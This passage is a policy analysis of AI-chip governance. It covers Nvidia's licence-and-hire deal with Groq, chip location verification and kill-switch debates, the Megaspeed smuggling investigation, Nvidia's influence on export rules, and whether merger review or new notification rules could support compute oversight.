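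The check still has gaps. A smuggler can disconnect a computer from the internet, so the check works only if Nvidia or the government investigates chips that stop responding. It also does not identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia will pass every location check, because the GPUs are in Malaysia. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a service for GPUs and CPUs (a computer's general-purpose processors) and does not mention LPUs. In a rack that combines GPUs and LPUs, the GPUs' location would also show where the LPUs are. LPUs running on their own, as in Groq's older systems, might not be detected.

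Location reporting on every Nvidia chip would cover about two-thirds of the AI computing power that companies now buy. Adding Google, AMD and Amazon chips would raise that to about 97%. A government therefore needs the cooperation of four American companies to cover nearly the whole market outside China. It would have needed five if Groq had stayed independent.

### Off switches and other limits inside the chip

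Other hardware-enabled mechanisms would go beyond reporting and restrict a chip's use. A geofence would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, and an off switch would let someone disable it remotely. Sastry and colleagues described a version in which a chip slows down unless a regulator renews the chip's licence.

No US law requires any of these mechanisms, and neither would the main proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act. The bill concerns chip location and, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, expressly rules out any interpretation that would require a kill switch or geofence.

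Nvidia has opposed such features more firmly than location checks. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers and hostile governments a target, and that customers can't trust hardware with a hidden control. Sastry and colleagues also worry about hackers, so the objection is serious. Nvidia also had a commercial motive, because Chinese regulators had summoned it a few days earlier to explain alleged security risks in the H20, the chip it designed for China.

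An off switch is the clearest case of a tool that only a chip's designer can provide. A government could order Nvidia to build one, but would depend on Nvidia's engineers to make it work and secure it against attackers. More competition among designers would not remove that dependence, since each would know its own chips best.

### How to count a rack that mixes GPUs and LPUs

All of these tools except location checks require somebody to measure compute, and Nvidia's LPX system makes that harder, because the usual count of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to what LPUs can do. Using the same specifications as in the comparison of export limits, one LPX rack is equivalent to the following numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips:

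| Measure | H200s equivalent to one LPX rack |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic (TPP) | About 155 |
| Speed of reading fast memory | About 7,900 |
| Capacity of that memory | Fewer than one |

None of these figures is a good guide to what the rack can do once it is connected to GPUs, because the combined output depends on the model, the input length and the software that divides the work. A regulator who adds up the arithmetic capacity of both racks gets a correct total of possible operations but will probably underestimate how many answers the system can produce. Tokens per second on standard models would again be a better measure.

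Mixed racks also complicate records of use. A cloud company that records only GPU-hours would miss the work LPUs do for the same customer. Mixed racks could also make it harder to count compute towards training thresholds. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from those that score well. Generating the answers is inference, but California's law counts compute used for reinforcement learning towards its threshold. A developer that used LPUs for this step would have to add the LPUs' operations to the GPUs' total.

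Nvidia's ownership of the software makes the records easier to collect, since one company can design a meter for both kinds of chip. If Groq had stayed independent and its LPUs had worked alongside Nvidia's GPUs, a regulator would have needed compatible figures from both companies, but could also have compared their claims. Now Nvidia designs both chips and can choose how to describe their combined performance.

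### One company to question

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how much a government can learn by questioning a dominant supplier. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. The Department of Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents inspected the company's site with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. No charges are public, and Megaspeed says it takes its duty to obey export controls "extremely seriously" (Associated Press, 2026).

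Investigators could send Nvidia one request and ask about every route by which its chips had reached Megaspeed. With five designers of similar size, they would have needed to ask all five. Nvidia is within the government's reach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* that the Justice Department has since subpoenaed the company as a witness. In early December, House investigators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more than 11 hours and its general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath.

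Nvidia's own checks were less impressive. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House committees that Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership structure had not worried Nvidia when it reviewed the company as a customer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) adds that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. The summary comes from the committee's Republican majority, which is critical of Nvidia, but it describes sworn testimony.

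Official accounts differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to the joint statement, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Teter said he ordered the block in October. The manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers also distribute its products in Southeast Asia, and Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told them about a later block on related companies. Nvidia dominates chip design, but many firms sell the finished computers, so a regulator who deals only with Nvidia does not control every sale.

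Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. This defence depends on what Nvidia suspected, so a company with weaker customer checks could more easily make the same claim truthfully. Huang also said no company can stop smuggling alone, which is a good reason not to leave the task to the supplier.

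Huang resigned on 12 November after press reports of extramarital relationships, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe she was a Chinese agent and never gave her confidential information. The board reinstated him on 23 November. This matters for oversight because the head of the dominant supplier had an undisclosed personal connection to a company under investigation, and sales records would not have revealed it.

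The scandal led Nvidia to set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and to begin looking for a chief compliance officer. Its requirement that foreign neoclouds verify their GPUs' locations came 18 days after Huang's resignation and three days before he testified to the Senate. Pressure on a single company can therefore quickly change practice across most of the market. But Nvidia had already offered the location-verification software as an optional extra for nearly a year, and made it compulsory only under pressure from the scandal.

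Nvidia also has commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could test what Nvidia now tells Congress about its customer checks if the standards cover those checks, but the accord will do little to improve oversight of chips if they cover only the safety of AI models. Because it is voluntary, the accord is weaker than a licence condition or a subpoena.

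### How Nvidia has influenced the rules

Nvidia says it opposes strict export controls because the United States benefits when other countries build their AI on American technology. Huang repeated this to the Senate and added that Americans should get the best chips first. He also said Nvidia must comply with whatever policy the government sets, though he has often tried to change that policy.

When the government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Huang argued that the controls were based on a mistaken belief that China could not make its own AI chips. He met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Teter testified that Huang had driven the push for those sales, according to Evans (2026) in *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China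 Chip Sales*.

Nvidia then helped the government write the conditions. Around early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, sent Teter a draft of the security terms for H200 sales to China. Teter passed it to Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits and presented the customers' position on a call with several US agencies. The House committee describes this as Chinese military companies helping to write US security conditions, which is too strong because the committee's own summary does not identify any edit that the government accepted. Officials often consult the companies that a rule will affect, but here the buyers whom the conditions were meant to restrain could comment through a seller that wanted the sale. Evans adds that Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s went after delivery.

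Nvidia also pays the government 25% of the revenue from H200s bound for China, which gives the government less reason to restrict those sales.

Nvidia also succeeded in Congress in 2025. It opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to serve American buyers before exporting scarce chips to China, and said that no American customer was short of chips. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill, but BIS put a similar condition into its January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, had supported the bill, so the main commercial opposition to Nvidia came from a buyer that wanted more chips.

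There is also weaker evidence that Nvidia influenced enforcement. In November 2026 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigation had stopped suddenly after Nvidia intervened. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises the claim. Teter contacted the investigators in August 2025, saying that Kessler had given him permission, and the case later moved to the Justice Department at its request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Teter has confirmed that he asked enforcement officials about the investigation, and they told him sharing information about it would be "highly unusual". The contact therefore happened, but nobody has shown that it stopped the investigation.

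CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports a broader allegation, also from unnamed sources, that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. The joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, released about two weeks earlier, says that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations. Both accounts could be true, because prosecuting smugglers is politically easier than investigating the company whose chips they smuggle.

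Trump's response to Huang's resignation is better evidence that the government depends on Nvidia, because governments rarely take such an interest in who runs a company they could easily replace. Trump publicly called for Huang's return as good for the country and later called him a "National Treasure", according to Orton (2026) in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Nvidia's board said that senior officials had advised it before the vote. Trump also told the company to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

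Nvidia doesn't always get its way. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) notes that the government extended its controls to remote access in November and that lawmakers from both parties called for tougher limits after the scandal. Much of Nvidia's influence also comes from its wealth and Huang's relationship with Trump, neither of which depended on Groq. An independent Groq, with a few hundred employees at most, would not have been an effective counterweight in Washington.

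### Would a rival have shown that a safeguard works?

Competition between chip designers can show regulators what is technically possible. If one company says a safety feature is impossible and another sells a chip that has it, regulators know the first company's claim is false.

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a law to verify where chips are after they are sold (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Lawmakers said the technology existed, but Nvidia did not confirm this publicly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of the resulting bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's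 representatives had told him privately that they could of course track chips. By mid-November the bill was one of three chip-security measures that senators might add to the annual defence bill.

Foster has no written record of the conversations, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia has since required some customers to use its own location software, which supports his account. The industry association may have been thinking of smaller members that lack Nvidia's resources, and the bill covers more than Nvidia's software does. Even so, Congress debated for about 18 months whether something was possible while Nvidia, the company best placed to know, said little in public.

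A rival might have settled the question earlier, but Groq was not an obvious candidate because it ran many of its chips in its own data centres. It already knew where those chips were, so it had little reason to develop a tracking system. Google and Amazon are in a similar position with most of their chips. AMD is a more likely source of a competing design because it sells to outside customers worldwide, and the Groq deal did not affect AMD.

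More rivals can also make a common safeguard harder to agree on. In a Verfassungsblog article, Belfield and Hua conclude that chip companies could structure an agreement on security features without breaking competition law, but that a badly designed one could keep new companies out of the market. If the largest designers adopted a standard that required an expensive verification service, Nvidia could spread the cost over millions of chips, while a start-up might have only a few thousand to spread it over.

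A dominant supplier can add a feature to its own chips without an agreement, which avoids the legal problem but not the effect on competitors. If a law required location checks and accepted only Nvidia's system, every other designer would need Nvidia's permission to sell, and Nvidia would receive data about their customers. Rebellions, whose next processor will go into Nvidia-based racks, could soon face a similar problem even without a new law. The draft Chip Security Act would give designers more options, because it would accept facility inspections or company attestations as well as location signals. Congress could protect smaller designers further by specifying how accurate a check must be and letting each company decide how to achieve that accuracy.

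## Would merger review have protected compute-based governance?

Merger review would have protected compute-based governance only indirectly. A filing would have made Nvidia wait and explain the deal before hiring Groq's engineers, and a full investigation might have kept a second designer of LPUs in business. But competition authorities judge whether a deal harms competition, and they had no power to demand location checks in Nvidia's chips or to keep LPUs out of China. Review could also have given other governments a say, including China's, whose conditions on an earlier Nvidia purchase later clashed with US export controls.

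### What a filing would have changed

If Nvidia and Groq had filed on 24 December 2025, the day they announced the deal, the 30-day wait would have ended on 23 January 2026. The form then in force required companies to explain their reasons for a deal, describe where their products competed, and submit papers in which directors, executives and the deal team had discussed its effect on competition. Those papers would have covered much of what Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia three months later, such as why it had not simply bought Groq. The agencies, unlike the senators, could have insisted on them, because the waiting period does not start until the filing is complete.

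Authorities can get such documents in other ways. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its August quarterly report that competition regulators in the EU, the United States, the UK, China and South Korea had sent it broad requests for information about its sales, partnerships and allocation of scarce chips. The Justice Department reportedly asked about Groq soon after the deal. A filing would mainly have meant that regulators asked their questions before the engineers moved.

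The delay from merger review could have mattered more than the documents. A full US merger investigation often takes about a year, and the companies must operate separately until it ends. Groq's engineers could have finished the new LPU as Groq employees. The talks with OpenAI might have continued, although OpenAI would have had reason to hesitate over a supplier that Nvidia might soon own. Customers would probably have waited longer for the rack that combines LPUs and GPUs.

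Export officials would have gained little from merger review. The HSR Act keeps filings confidential, with exceptions for legal proceedings and Congress, and in 1985 two federal appeals courts refused to let the FTC share them with state attorneys general, so BIS could not have counted on seeing Nvidia's filing. The form also has no questions about where a company will sell its chips or what security features they will have.

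### What reviewers may weigh

A US court can block a merger that may substantially lessen competition. The European Commission similarly asks whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition. Neither test lets an authority approve an anticompetitive merger because it would leave fewer chip designers to supervise, or block a merger that doesn't harm competition because the buyer has weak customer checks.

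Groq's tiny market share would have been the main obstacle in a competition case, but a recent European judgment makes it less of one. On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block the travel site Booking from buying eTraveli, which sells flights. Booking had between 60% and 70% of the hotel market, and the court accepted that the deal might have added only "a few tenths of a per cent" to that share. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, searched 1,015 EU competition judgments and found no earlier one in which the harm from a merger was that it preserved weak competition instead of reducing competition.

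The figures are close to those for Nvidia, which had about two-thirds of AI computing power when Groq had at most 0.4%. The court also relied on the strong network effects in hotel booking, where a platform becomes more useful as more people use it, and on flights being one of the few ways of winning customers that Booking did not yet dominate. Nvidia's software has a comparable effect because developers learn the tools that most other developers use, and Nvidia had no fast-inference product like Groq's. A lawyer could make a respectable case from this comparison.

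The case would still be risky. Booking could still appeal when Schrepel wrote. The law firm Weil thinks the judgment sets a low threshold for intervention against dominant buyers, but notes that the UK's CMA cleared the same deal. Nvidia could also argue that its money and GPUs brought the LPU to market faster. The Commission's draft merger guidelines would help Nvidia make that argument because they give such efficiencies more weight, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*.

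A successful case might not have helped compute governance either. An authority could have blocked the deal, or accepted it on condition that Nvidia license the LPU to a rival and keep selling it without GPUs. Either outcome would have given customers more choice and encouraged a supply of inference compute that needs neither TSMC's factories nor HBM, two of the chokepoints that governments use. That would have been good for competition between chip designers, but it would have made the supply chain harder for a government to close.

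Competition officials have begun to discuss AI safety, though mostly in connection with agreements between AI companies. In September 2026 a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Arm, Mellanox and Run:ai

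Nvidia has put several purchases through merger review, with very different results.

| Company | Price | Announced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox | $6.9 billion | March 2019 | Approved by April 2020, with Chinese conditions |
| Arm | $40 billion | September 2020 | Abandoned in February 2022 |
| Run:ai | $700 million | April 2024 | Cleared by the European Commission without conditions in December 2024 |

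Arm is the case in which review clearly kept a supplier independent. The British company licenses processor designs to most of the chip industry, including Nvidia's rivals. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to hold those rivals back and learn their plans. The European Commission and the CMA had also found serious concerns. Nvidia gave up two months later but kept a 20-year licence to Arm's designs, so it obtained the technology while Arm kept its engineers and its other customers. The Arm licence supports Kazimirov's view that Nvidia should have to explain why a simple non-exclusive licence from Groq was not enough.

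Arm was a far easier case for regulators than Groq would have been, because many large companies already depended on Arm and could complain, as Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm reportedly did. Groq had few customers of that size.

The Mellanox review did much less to limit Nvidia. Mellanox, an Israeli-American company, made the networking equipment that links processors in large clusters, so the acquisition let Nvidia sell both the processors and the connections between them. US authorities let the waiting period expire, and the European Commission and Mexico approved the deal, according to AIwire's *NVIDIA Receives Approval to Proceed with Mellanox Acquisition from China’s Antitrust Authority* (2020). Only China imposed conditions. Nvidia's present strength in AI clusters therefore comes partly from a merger that authorities examined for 13 months and allowed.

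Run:ai, an Israeli company, makes software that allocates GPUs among users and jobs. Its revenue was negligible, so Nvidia's acquisition of it fell below the EU's thresholds, but Italy's competition authority used its power to call in smaller deals and referred the case to Brussels, according to EU Reporter. The Commission examined whether Nvidia could make the software work badly with rival chips, and concluded that customers had alternatives. Such software could also help a regulator see who is using a cluster, but that was outside the scope of a merger case.

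Nvidia sued even though it had won clearance. It argues that the Commission may not accept a referral based on Italy's loosely defined call-in power, and that Italy made its request too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). The court had not ruled by mid-June.

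Nvidia still buys companies outright. In September 2026 it agreed to pay about $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models (Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*). US law requires a filing for a deal of that size. Groq designed processors, whereas Run:ai and Hugging Face do not. This difference is consistent with the suspicion that Nvidia chose a licence for the deal most likely to concern a regulator, but equally consistent with Nvidia wanting Hugging Face's users and brand, which no licence-and-hire deal would bring.

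### How a merger condition collided with export controls

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) received the Mellanox filing in April 2019, formally opened its review in February 2020 and approved the deal with seven conditions on 16 April. The Chinese newspaper Global Times (2024) lists some of them. Nvidia could not force Chinese customers to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment together, and could not give worse service, prices or software functions to those who bought them separately. In 2020 these were ordinary competition remedies.

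US export controls then changed their meaning. From 2022 Nvidia could not sell its best data-centre chips in China, so it designed weaker ones. SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024, days after the US tightened its chip controls, and announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia on 15 September 2025. According to Nvidia, SAMR found that the company had discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers by complying with US law, which required it to offer them degraded products.

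The finding came during trade talks between the two governments, and Fortune (2025) reported that observers largely saw it as a signal from Beijing. In November the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies. An unnamed US official said these included the Nvidia and Qualcomm cases (SupplyChainBrain, 2025), so a merger condition had become something to trade for tariff cuts. Nvidia still warned in its August 2026 report that it might face fines or restrictions on its networking business if the regulators ruled against it.

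China can also stop a deal by not ruling on it. Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower, an Israeli chipmaker, in August 2023 because SAMR had not approved it in time.

A conventional purchase of Groq might have given Beijing the same opening. Groq probably had too little Chinese revenue to require a filing there, but since 2022 SAMR has been able to demand one for smaller deals that it thinks may restrict competition. It could have asked Nvidia to promise Chinese customers equal access to LPUs, which Nvidia could not have provided without US licences. Nvidia has not explained why it chose a licence-and-hire deal, but the choice was convenient for Washington in one way, because it left Beijing with no merger to approve.

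This advantage is smaller than it would have been a few years ago. Nvidia says its licensed H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, so threats to that business carry less weight. SAMR can also put pressure on Nvidia without a new merger while it has the Mellanox conditions.

### Gatekeepers other than competition authorities

Some governments screen deals for national security, which is closer than competition to the concerns of compute governance.

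| Gatekeeper | What it screens | Could it have covered Nvidia and Groq? |
|---|---|---|
| US foreign-investment committee (CFIUS) | Foreign control of US businesses, and some smaller foreign stakes | No, because both are American |
| UK government, National Security and Investment Act | Company purchases and rights to use sensitive assets, including designs | Only if Groq's designs had a link to the UK |
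| South Korea's trade ministry | Foreign purchases of companies with protected technology, and transfers of the technology itself | No |
| BIS | Exports of controlled chips and designs | Not the deal itself, which was domestic |

If a foreign company copied Nvidia's method with an American chip start-up, CFIUS might not be able to review the deal. It can review a purchase that gives a foreign buyer control of a US business, but a non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers might not give the buyer control. When Congress rewrote the committee's powers in 2018, an early draft would have covered transfers of intellectual property to foreign companies through arrangements such as joint ventures. Business groups objected, and Congress left such transfers to export controls. A foreign buyer would still need a BIS licence to take controlled chip designs to many countries. BIS also treats showing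 such designs to a foreign engineer inside the United States as an export to that engineer's country.

The UK's rules fit licence-and-hire deals much better. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the government can intervene when someone gains the right to use a sensitive asset, even if the original owner can still use it. The first transaction the government blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Beijing company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology. The Act applies to buyers of every nationality. If Nvidia made a Groq-style deal with a British chip designer, ministers could examine the licence on security grounds even if the CMA decided there was no merger, but they could not examine the hiring on its own.

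Rebellions shows how the Korean system can work in a company's favour. The journalist 권 explains that if the government classes its chips as a national core or strategic technology, a foreign takeover could need the trade ministry's approval. The state had also chosen Rebellions for the first direct investment from its National Growth Fund, worth 250 billion won. Korean law lets companies with strategic technology agree with designated specialists that they will not join a foreign competitor for a set period, so it can restrict the movement of people as well as designs. Nobody has shown that these rules affected Rebellions' talks with Nvidia. If they applied, a purchase would have been slower and less certain than the memorandum of understanding that Yonhap reported the two companies signed in November.

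Security screening also has a weakness as a tool for compute governance, because governments use it to keep technology away from rivals and seldom object when a friendly company becomes more dominant. An American agency with a security mandate might well have welcomed Nvidia's deal, since it kept Groq's engineers in the country and gave their chip a stronger manufacturer.

### Should licence-and-hire deals be notifiable?

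The most direct reform would extend merger notification to these deals. The FTC and the Justice Department asked for views on this in March 2026 but did not propose a rule. The FTC set a precedent in 2013 by requiring drug companies to report certain exclusive patent licences. A federal appeals court upheld that rule in 2015, even though it covered only one industry. Including non-exclusive licences would be a larger step, because the owner keeps its rights.

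A narrower trigger might answer the complaint that such a rule would catch ordinary licences. The rule could require companies to file only when a buyer pays more than the usual threshold for a licence and also offers jobs to, say, half of the licensor's technical staff. This would have covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Nvidia's with Groq and Poolside, but not Amazon's with Covariant. A buyer could avoid filing by offering jobs to only 49%. Because the HSR Act covers only shares and assets, a test that counted employees would be safer from legal challenge if Congress enacted it.

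Another approach is to let authorities call in deals below the normal thresholds. Nine EU countries have this power and another 12 are due to get it (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). The Irish official, Geoffrey Gray, called the power pro-business because Ireland introduced it while raising its ordinary thresholds, which should cut its roughly 100 annual filings by about half. Companies object that they cannot know in advance which deals an authority will pick, and Nvidia makes this argument in its case over Run:ai. Gray worries that a win for Nvidia would leave several national authorities to review the same deal at different times. Most countries with the power have used it only once, and it covers a licence-and-hire deal only if the authority can show that the deal is a merger.

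### Review after closing, and what remedy it could bring

Senator Warren's office published the senators' request that US agencies block or reverse unlawful deals. Existing law already lets the agencies try this, but a remedy is hard to find once the engineers have moved. For deals between large technology companies and AI model developers, Kazimirov proposed making the buyer give up influence elsewhere. If Google absorbed Character.AI's team, for example, it would have to give up some of its influence over Anthropic, whose models it would need less.

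He concedes that this does not work for Nvidia, which has no comparable relationship with a competing chip designer to give up. He also thinks that intervention is fairly improbable and could slow AI developers who rely on Nvidia's chips. An order to license the LPU on fixed terms, with help from Nvidia's engineers, might do more, but a court would have to supervise it for years. The Chinese lawyer whom Global Times interviewed about Mellanox raised the same objection to conditions on a technology company's behaviour.

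### Staff mobility and start-up exits

Any reform has to leave engineers free to change jobs. The FTC tried in 2024 to ban most non-compete clauses, but a court struck down the rule and the FTC stopped defending it in 2025. A filing duty on the buyer would not stop anyone from resigning, but it would delay the payments that make a group move worthwhile. During a long review, some engineers would leave for other companies and customers would look for other suppliers.

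Investors would also dislike the delay, and fewer of them might fund chip designers if large companies stopped making such offers. This objection is weaker against notification than against a ban, because most reviewed mergers go through.

### Telling export officials about chip technology

Another possibility is to require companies to tell BIS when a large licence or group hire moves advanced chip technology, even within the United States. This would extend the registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed for chips to cover chip designs. It is the least developed of the ideas, and none of the senators' questions to Nvidia concerned it.

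Defence exporters already have a similar duty, but makers of AI chips do not. A company registered with the State Department as an arms manufacturer must report changes in its ownership and senior officers within five days, and must give 60 days' notice before selling control to a foreign buyer.

Such a rule would put little burden on companies if it covered only deals above a high price. Its benefit would also be modest, because BIS already controls exports of the designs and learned of the Groq deal from the news. It would help most with smaller transactions that nobody announces, such as Nvidia's with Enfabrica. A notice could also record which company now employs the engineers, so that BIS would know whom to ask about a chip's location checks or how to measure its performance. If BIS kept that record confidential and could not block the deal, the rule would not give Beijing an opening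 to impose its own conditions.
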